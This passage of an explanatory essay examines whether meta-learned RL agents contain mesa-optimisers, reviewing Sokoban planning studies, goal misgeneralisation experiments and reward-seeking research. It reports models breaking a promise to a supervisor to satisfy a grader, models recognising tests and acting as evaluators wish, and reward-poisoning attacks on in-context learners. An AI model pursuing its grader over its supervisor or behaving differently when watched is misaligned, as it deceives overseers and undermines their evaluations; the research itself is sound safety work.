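But an agent can gain the bits without a search. For example, an agent that switches arms after a loss also narrows two policies down to one. The model is a reason to expect adaptation within each task, which RL² agents certainly show, but not specifically search.

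Memory also favours learned optimisation, because it lets a network build on intermediate results. Hubinger and colleagues called a network that stores information across episodes "completely hypothetical". RL² agents had done this since 2016, in Duan and colleagues' sense of "episode", so the remark applies only to memory that lasts from one trial to the next.

### Reasons to expect a fixed rule

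The same paper explains why many trained networks are probably not optimisers. If training uses far more computation than running the network does, it is usually more efficient to do the work during training and store the result as heuristics. Wang and colleagues' bandit network was trained on about two million pulls but chose each arm in one pass through 48 recurrent units, which leaves little room for comparing possible futures.

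Some tasks don't require search. Hubinger and colleagues give noughts and crosses as an example, since simple rules are enough for perfect play. In many bandit tasks, a network can also come close to the best possible reward by updating a few statistics and applying a fixed rule to them.

Gradient descent must also be able to reach the optimiser through small steps that each improve performance. A partly formed search procedure may be useless, but even a rough count of wins helps, and a more accurate count helps more. Training may therefore produce a network that counts, even if a search would eventually do better.

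### One bandit, three programs

In Wang and colleagues' easy correlated bandit, one arm gives a reward 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. The three programs below could all play it, and they illustrate the definitions.

| Program | What it stores | How it chooses | Reward in 3 pulls | Reward in 10 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay | its last pull and the result | repeats after a win, switches after a loss | 2.14 | 7.88 |
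| Lookup table | the points for left minus the points for right | looks up the arm listed for that score | 2.14 | 8.38 |
| Planner | the probability that left is better | works through possible future pulls and results, and takes the arm with the best expected total | 2.14 | 8.38 |

As before, a win on the left or a loss on the right is a point for left. Over ten pulls, choosing at random would earn 5 on average, and always pulling the better arm would earn 9.

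Over three pulls, all the programs earn the same on average, because a second result can cancel the first but not reverse it. Over ten pulls, win-stay falls slightly behind because a single unlucky result makes it leave the better arm. The other two earn the same on average however long the task lasts.

Only the planner clearly searches. Each pull has two possible arms and two possible results, so a simple planner would examine 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences before its first pull. A table with 19 entries produces the same choices. Hubinger and colleagues exclude tables, saying that a model which learns the right output for each input separately can never be a mesa-optimiser.

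A planner may have filled in the table, or training may have filled it in by trial and error. In both cases the search took place before the task began.

The boundary is less clear if a short program, "pull the arm with more points", replaces the table. The program compares two options by score and takes the higher one, which is a small search. But an image classifier that outputs its highest-scoring label does this too, and Hubinger and colleagues say that such classifiers are not, in general, optimisers. A useful definition therefore has to require more than taking a maximum. The planner scores each choice by predicting what would follow from it, whereas the short program only tallies past results.

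### The 2020 debate

Adam Scholl, who wrote the LessWrong post about Matt Botvinick's group, thought the learning algorithm the group had noticed was a fairly clear case of mesa-optimisation. He also took it as tentative evidence that training strongly tends towards mesa-optimisation.

Rohin Shah thought the result was predictable from basic theory, and asked readers what they thought they had learned about mesa-optimisation. If the term means that a network's weights encode a search, good behaviour is almost no evidence for it, because the network may have stored what to do. If it means that a policy learns without gradient descent, any generally intelligent policy must do that, so another example should not change anyone's expectations.

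Shah acknowledged that Nevan Wichers had already made the point about behaviour. Wichers suggested that an agent choosing between pictures could usually pick the one that had recently brought the most reward, and sometimes pick at random. It would never need to consider and evaluate possible actions.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, replied that the researchers had evidence of a better strategy than repeating the last winner, a strategy that would need only a single unit. In this view, the network carries out amortised Bayesian inference. Its hidden state tracks the sufficient statistics, and a fairly simple rule turns them into actions. Gwern cited work by Ortega and colleagues and by Rabinowitz in support.

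Gwern responds well to the charge that the agent is crude, but the reply does not show that the agent is a mesa-optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. A network that tracks statistics and applies a simple rule is more like a lookup table than a planner. The simulation tests by Mikulik and colleagues only partly fit this description and were not designed to detect whether the network performs a search.

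Evan Hubinger joined the discussion and agreed that the work revealed nothing about the network's internal structure, and so nothing new about mesa-optimisation. Scholl found this hard to reconcile with Hubinger's paper, which had described such research as the closest thing to mesa-optimisation. The two statements are compatible, because a set-up can be the most likely to produce an optimiser even if nobody has checked whether it did.

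Scholl also found it hard to imagine how Duan and colleagues' agent could find its target in a maze so quickly without searching. The agent does search the maze, but the definition concerns a search inside the network. A robot that follows the left-hand wall can explore a maze without ever comparing two routes. Scholl's other example was the two-step task, where the agent's choices looked like planning. Later analysis suggested that a similar agent only tracks which state is better.

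Part of the disagreement was about the word "optimisation". Abram Demski had argued in *Selection vs Control* that it covers two kinds of process. A selection process can evaluate many candidates and keep the best. A control process has to steer as events unfold, like a thermostat, and need not represent its goal explicitly. Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only selection, whereas Demski did not want to reserve the word for either kind.

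Under this distinction, the outer algorithm of RL² performs selection, because it can run thousands of trials and strengthen whatever worked. A bandit agent that tracks statistics is a controller, because each of its pulls is real, counts towards its reward and can't be taken back. Demski first treated the DeepMind result as significant evidence that mesa-optimisation is common, but after the discussion considered it only weak evidence.

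### Gradient descent inside transformers

Since 2020, researchers have looked inside networks for the missing evidence. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues studied transformers that predict the next element of a sequence (*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, 2023). In their simplest tests, a hidden linear rule generated each sequence, so the network had to infer the rule from the earlier elements.

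They proposed that the network sets up its own problem, finding the rule that best fits the sequence, and then solves it. Their hand-written version of this algorithm takes six steps to make the problem easier to solve, then applies one step of gradient descent in the last layer. In the trained networks, a linear decoder could recover the quantities that the algorithm needs, more accurately with each layer. Decoding alone is weak evidence, but we would expect this gradual improvement if the layers carry out successive steps.

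*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that training a one-layer transformer with linear attention converges to a network that performs one step of gradient descent on a least-squares problem, if the starting points of the training sequences satisfy a certain condition. The network recovers the true rule only under a stricter condition.

A small example shows why one step may not be enough. Suppose the rule is y = 2x and the network has to find the factor w. Starting from w = 0, one step of size η on the error ½Σ(y − wx)² gives

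w = η Σ xy.

With η = 0.2, the data (1, 2) and (2, 4) give w = 2, which is correct. The data (1, 2) and (3, 6) follow the same rule but give w = 4. A single step of fixed size works only if the inputs have the right scale.

The example also shows how little an "optimiser" may involve. The formula multiplies each x by its y, adds the products and scales the sum. This is a step of gradient descent, but anyone who saw only the formula would hardly call it a search. The word "optimiser" better fits several steps in a row, each correcting the error left by the previous one.

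These networks come closer to the definition than a table does, because their computation follows from an identifiable objective, the error on the sequence so far. But they only predict, so they aren't evidence that a network trained on reward searches for good actions.

### Planning inside a Sokoban agent

The best evidence of learned search over actions comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers trained a recurrent network called DRC on the game with model-free reinforcement learning, the same general kind of outer algorithm that RL² uses. The network has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times before each move.

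In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They trained linear decoders to predict, for every square of the board, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction, and trained others to predict the agent's own path. The decoders did far better with the network's activations as input than with the board itself, so the network had already done much of the computation needed for these predictions.

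The researchers then changed the plans. In levels designed with a short and a long route, they added the decoders' directions to the activations to make the network represent the long one. When they did this in the final layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6 per cent. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of cases, respectively.

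Time to compute also helped. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps at the start, the decoded plan became steadily more accurate. During training, the ability to solve more levels with this extra time appeared together with the decodable plans. A lookup table would gain nothing from waiting. (The same test is harder to run on a bandit agent, since repeating its last input would look like another win or loss.)

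Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the plan the network represents predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also found that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives the network more time to compute, and that training rewards this behaviour.

Bush and colleagues' evidence that the network evaluates its plans consists mainly of examples in which it drops a blocked route for a better one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, describe a mechanism for this:

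1. The network marks the first squares of possible paths, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
2. Its recurrent weights extend each path, a few squares at a time.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. Where two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

Of the network's 96 channels (separate maps of the board in its hidden state), 59 carry these paths. When the researchers stopped those channels from keeping information between steps, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. The number of channels explains only part of the difference, because disrupting 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a drop of 41.3 per cent. Multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4 let the agent solve a 40-by-40-square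 level, although it had trained on 10-by-10 boards.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that goal-directed mesa-optimisers exist and that this network is one. The evidence that it performs a search is strong. The network represents alternative paths, extends them, rejects some and acts on the path it selects.

It is less clear that the network has an explicit objective. The strength of a path is somewhat like a score, but it doesn't reflect the path's length, even though every step reduces the reward. The network favours short paths because they usually connect a box to a target sooner. Part of what it optimises is therefore built into how the search runs, rather than into a value the search uses. Under a strict reading of Hubinger and colleagues' definition, it is a borderline case.

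### Learning without search, and search without learning

RL² was designed for agents that must infer a hidden task from rewards. The Sokoban agent has no hidden task to infer, because it sees the whole board and the rules never change. Its hidden state holds a plan, whereas a bandit agent has hardly anything to plan and uses its hidden state to hold evidence about the arms. Learning within a task and searching for actions are separate abilities, and a network can have just one of them.

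| | No search over plans | Search over plans |
|---|---|---|
| Does not learn from reward within the task | an agent that always pulls the safe arm | the Sokoban agent |
| Learns from reward within the task | the lookup table and, probably, most trained bandit agents | the planner |

The 2016 papers demonstrated a learned learning algorithm. The Sokoban studies demonstrate a learned search, which makes it more plausible that an RL² agent could contain one, because the Sokoban agents, like RL² agents, have recurrent memory and learn from reward without a built-in model of the environment. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network without recurrent memory and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

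To find both learning and planning in one network, researchers could train an RL² agent on a version of Sokoban with a hidden rule, such as a floor colour that boxes can't cross, and change the colour for every trial. The agent would have to discover the colour by trial and error and then plan around it. If researchers altered only the part of the hidden state that stores the colour, and the decoded plan took a new route before the agent moved, the network's search would be using what it had learned. A bandit can't provide this test because its best policy fits in a table.

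## What goal does the inner algorithm pursue?

A bandit agent that only keeps a tally still settles on one arm rather than another. We can therefore ask what its learning is directed at, even if the network contains no search. The obvious answer is reward, but in RL² that word can refer to:

- the training reward, which the outer algorithm adds up over each trial and uses to change the weights;
- the reward input, which is the number the network receives at its next step;
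- the behavioural objective, which is whatever the trained agent's behaviour tends to bring about.

The term "behavioural objective" comes from Hubinger and colleagues. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses it for the reward an agent appears to optimise, rather than the one its designers intended.

During training, the program sends the same reward to the outer algorithm and to the network's input. Once the weights are frozen, only the reward in the input affects the agent, and anyone who controls it can mislead the agent. If a program reports a reward of 1 after every pull of the left arm, regardless of the true reward, a trained bandit player should settle on that arm. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) treats such false rewards as a security threat, because an attacker can use them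 against the learning algorithm that a network runs in its context.

The agent's reaction to false rewards doesn't reveal its behavioural objective, though. It would pull left whether its behaviour were directed at a high reward input or at real payouts, with the input serving only as evidence of them. To learn more, testers need a situation in which different signals favour different arms.

### Why training leaves the question open

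The outer algorithm compares policies only by the reward they collect in sampled trials. If two policies act alike in every training trial, they earn the same reward, even if they would act differently elsewhere. One of them may competently pursue the wrong goal in a new situation, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

Training situations that reveal a wrong goal may not help much if they are rare. Suppose two policies differ in one trial out of 1,000, and the wrong one loses 10 there. Its average reward is only 0.01 lower, so a training run that ends slightly short of the maximum could produce either. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that approximately maximising expected reward is vulnerable to this failure if the revealing situations are rare enough. It proposes instead minimising the largest expected regret over all possible environments,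 so that the loss of 10 counts in full however rare it is, and proves that this objective is robust to the failure. DeepMind's training of AdA was similar in that it favoured tasks with high estimated regret. Neither approach can help with a situation that is missing from the pool of tasks.

### A light that comes on with the reward

In a hypothetical two-armed bandit, a light comes on whenever a pull yields a reward. The network receives both the reward and the state of the light as inputs. The two always match in training, so the inner algorithm could learn which arm is better from either one.

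We then freeze the weights and separate the signals, so that the left arm always gives reward but never turns on the light, and the right arm always turns on the light but never gives reward. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the agent starts with a random arm, repeats its choice after what it treats as a win, and otherwise switches.

| What the agent treats as a win | What it does | Average reward in 100 pulls | Average number of times the light comes on |
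|---|---|---|---|
| the reward input | settles on the left | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| the light | settles on the right | 0.5 | 99.5 |
| either signal | stays with its first arm | 50 | 50 |
| only both together | switches after every pull | 50 | 50 |

All four agents would have earned the same reward in training. The agent that accepts either signal and the one that requires both have the same averages even here, so a tester would have to compare their sequences of choices to tell them apart.

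The agent that follows the light is still learning. If the light moved to the left arm, the agent would move there too. But it wouldn't learn to follow the reward input in a longer trial, because the rule for what counts as a win is in its weights. If some training trials had separated the signals, following the light would have earned less reward in those trials, and training would have pushed the agent towards following the reward input.

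It is hard to predict which signal a real network would use. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 tests, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape tended to matter more in 108 agents that had learned to reach coloured shapes. They tested each agent in 276 environments, each with a different pair of objects.

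The agents' choices were still orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent. In 89.73 per cent of the pairs held back for testing, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different goal. An agent can therefore have fairly consistent preferences that its training reward never specified. These agents did not learn within a task, so the result can't show whether an inner learning algorithm would be equally consistent about what it treats as success.

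### The coin and the end of the level

The best-known example of goal misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

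These networks had no memory, so they could not have learned within a level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with a network that had an LSTM and got the same result. The new agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it usually hit the coin by accident. Memory could hardly have helped, because the only reward comes from reaching the coin. Until then, the agent gets no evidence that the end of the level is the wrong place to go.

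### Following a harmful guide

Shah and colleagues also report a case that does involve learning within a task. An agent in a 3D world with obstacles must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. It gets a reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a penalty for visiting a wrong one, and it receives its past reward as an input. In training, a partner that knew the order often showed the way, then disappeared partway through the episode. The agent learned to follow its partner, remember the order and continue alone.

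The researchers tested each pairing of agent and partner with 100 random seeds, in worlds of 32 by 32 metres with five spheres. One partner, the "anti-expert", always went to a wrong sphere. The agent kept following it and received repeated penalties. It scored far worse than a random policy, which usually ends up with a reward of 0 or 1.

Like the light, the partner had always been a reliable guide in training, so an agent that followed it had little need to check the reward input. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the 2022 paper that introduced the agent, reports that an agent whose partner never disappeared in training came to depend on it and could not solve the task alone. Making the partner disappear taught the agent to remember, but the partner was still always reliable when present.

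An ideal reasoner with the same experience would consider it impossible to be penalized while following a partner, and Bayes' rule doesn't say what to conclude from such an event. If one in ten partners in training had been an anti-expert, a single penalty would have been enough to identify one. The agent's developers therefore suggested training with a wider range of partners.

The result is limited evidence about RL². Training required the network to predict the partner's position, which probably made the partner more prominent than the reward input. We also can't tell from the agent's behaviour whether it had the wrong goal or trusted its guide too much. Shah and colleagues define a goal by what the behaviour achieves, whether or not the network represents one. However, as DeepMind (2022) points out, the researchers had not designed this agent to fail, whereas the CoinRun levels were built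 to expose the problem.

A wrong goal can also arise from the context. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion weights, ten worked examples in which a computer asks for the values of unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Every example had exactly two unknowns. The model handled one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, it still asked needless questions such as "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering. The weights stayed fixed and there were no rewards, so the ambiguity was in the prompt's examples. An RL² agent could make both kinds of mistake, by treating the wrong signal as a win or by drawing the wrong conclusion from experience that varies too little.

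### Recent tests with language models

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studied language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning to choose between tools. In training, a superficial cue in the prompt usually appeared with tasks that used a search tool. When at least 80 per cent of the examples with the cue used search, the agents later searched needlessly on maths problems that contained the cue. The effect largely vanished at 70 per cent and below. An extra reward for using tools only when necessary almost eliminated the needless searches without making the answers less accurate.

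The share of exceptions needed to protect an agent evidently varies. In CoinRun, exceptions in 2 per cent of levels made a large difference, while here exceptions in 20 per cent of examples were not enough.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated what a model believes its developers want from what it believes its grader, the program that scores its answers in training, rewards. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described company leaders who prefer honesty and a grader that rewards finishing the task. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

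| Version of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training | Broke the promise if the grader rewards task completion | Broke it if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The later version was much more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader. In a separate comparison on coding style, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its choices towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, while a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

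The model acquired these beliefs through changes to its weights, so the experiment concerns what a trained model's behaviour is directed at, not which signal an inner algorithm learns from. None of these recent studies trains an agent that learns from reward within a task on two signals that always agree, and then separates the signals. The test with the harmful guide is still the closest to such an experiment.

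### Objectives that match only in training

Hubinger and colleagues raised the general problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization* that a trained network which is itself an optimiser may have a different objective from the one used to train it. They call such a network pseudo-aligned if it performs well on the training data only because the two objectives happen to agree there.

Nobody has shown that RL² agents contain an explicit objective, but Shah and colleagues argue that the same failure can occur without one, and without any search. The agent that follows the light loses the reward whether its network plans or only counts.

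More varied training solved the problem in CoinRun, but designers have to know what to vary. Shah and colleagues point out that countless features of the world stay fixed throughout training, and any of them might matter later. Højmark and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a model correctly anticipates its grader and so earns full reward in every training situation. Adding more situations may never penalise such a model.

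### Is reward what the agent seeks?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that people too readily assume that agents trained on reward will seek reward. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. The argument concerns policy gradient methods, the kind used in RL². These methods strengthen the computations that lead to reward, and those computations may be about the task. A robot rewarded for putting away rubbish may learn to recognise and collect rubbish without representing the reward.

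Turner argues that training selects equally for reward and for everything that always goes with it, in response to the common reply that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environments, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. The same reasoning applies to the light example.

RL² is a harder case for Turner's argument than the robot. The robot can do its job without any information about reward, but a bandit player without the reward input does no better than chance, so from the start training strengthens computations that use reward. The agent may still use the input only as evidence about which arm is better. In an ordinary bandit, nobody can distinguish this from seeking a high number, because the agent's only task is to collect reward. In a task with other evidence of success, such as the spheres,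 an agent may largely disregard the reward input.

The o3 results are the best recent evidence that reward can become a target, but they fall short of Turner's definition. A model that breaks a promise in order to finish a task still finishes the task. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking if it satisfies the grader only as a means to another end. Turner has since acknowledged that language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, which makes it easier for training to strengthen reasoning about reward. He now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce one spontaneously.

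### Steered optimisers and the evolution analogy

Hubinger and colleagues' scenario resembles evolution, in which a slow outer search produced brains that learn. In *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*, Byrnes (2020) describes an alternative in which people could write the learning algorithm themselves and use rewards to steer it as it learns. Byrnes thinks other parts of the brain steer the neocortex in a similar way. A steered algorithm might also acquire goals its designers did not intend, but its reward would continue to shape what it learns.

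If a frozen RL² agent follows the light, it receives a reward of 0 after every pull on the right, but its weights don't change.

Byrnes's later essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) probably won't arise through an automated search that designs a complete learner from scratch. Automated design works best for algorithms that take little compute to run and are extremely complicated, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on a few simple principles, so people are well placed to design them. Byrnes prefers to compare the human genome to the code engineers write, and learning over a lifetime to the training run.

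Byrnes considered meta-learning as an objection, but took it to mean adjusting a few settings in a human-designed algorithm, while allowing for possible exceptions. RL² is an exception because training determines how its inner algorithm works. Oh and colleagues' learned update rule outperformed several human-designed algorithms, which also counts against the claim that people are better placed to design learning algorithms.

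Byrnes could reply that these inner learners are too limited, and that general intelligence needs an outer algorithm that keeps editing the system's knowledge as it thinks. AdA, for example, stopped improving after about twice as many attempts as it had in training. This reply is weaker now than when Byrnes wrote, because language models have become far more capable while still working through each problem with fixed weights.

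The two views call for different safeguards. A steered system needs a trustworthy reward for as long as it learns, because a faulty reward can give it new goals. A faulty reward input can mislead a frozen RL² agent until its memory resets, but it can't change the goal encoded in its weights.

### Testing agents that keep learning

An RL² agent's response to an input depends on what has happened since its last reset. In a two-armed bandit with wins and losses, each pull has four possible combinations of arm and result. There are therefore about a trillion possible histories of 20 pulls, and a test can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

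A short test can miss a problem even when the agent's rule for acting stays the same. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in 25-step episodes in a grid with apples, monsters and shields. Apples gave a reward, and shields protected the agent from monsters. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so collecting shields made sense. In a 200-step test, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, which a 25-step test would not have revealed. Agents trained in episodes of 100 or 200 steps switched to apples.

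In that grid, the situation changed during the episode, and in RL² the agent's own rule can change too. For example, an agent might check the reward input at the start of each trial, then rely on the light once the two had agreed often enough. If testers separated the signals on the first pull, the agent would follow the reward and they would miss the problem. To find it, they would have to let the signals agree for perhaps 50 pulls first.

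Fixed weights make such tests easier to run. Testers can save the hidden state partway through a trial and run copies of the agent from that point with different continuations, as Rabinowitz did to measure what a network had learned. They can also vary the earlier experience and check whether the agent still responds to the same signal.

If the weights also keep changing, even a saved copy soon goes out of date. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned continuously in a world where trees grew back more slowly when few were left. Its reward rose as it got better at chopping, then fell to almost nothing once it had cut down nearly all the trees. It took a long time to learn to chop sustainably. The agent would have received an excellent score if it had been evaluated at the first peak, just before the collapse.

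Capable models may also recognise that they are being tested. When Højmark and colleagues put the conflict between grader and user in the prompt, some models treated it as a trap and chose what they thought the evaluators wanted to see. This was one reason the researchers implanted the beliefs through training instead.

As a precaution, operators can reset a frozen agent's memory before it has run longer than it did in testing. The reset erases what the agent has learned about its current task, but returns it to the starting state that the testers examined.
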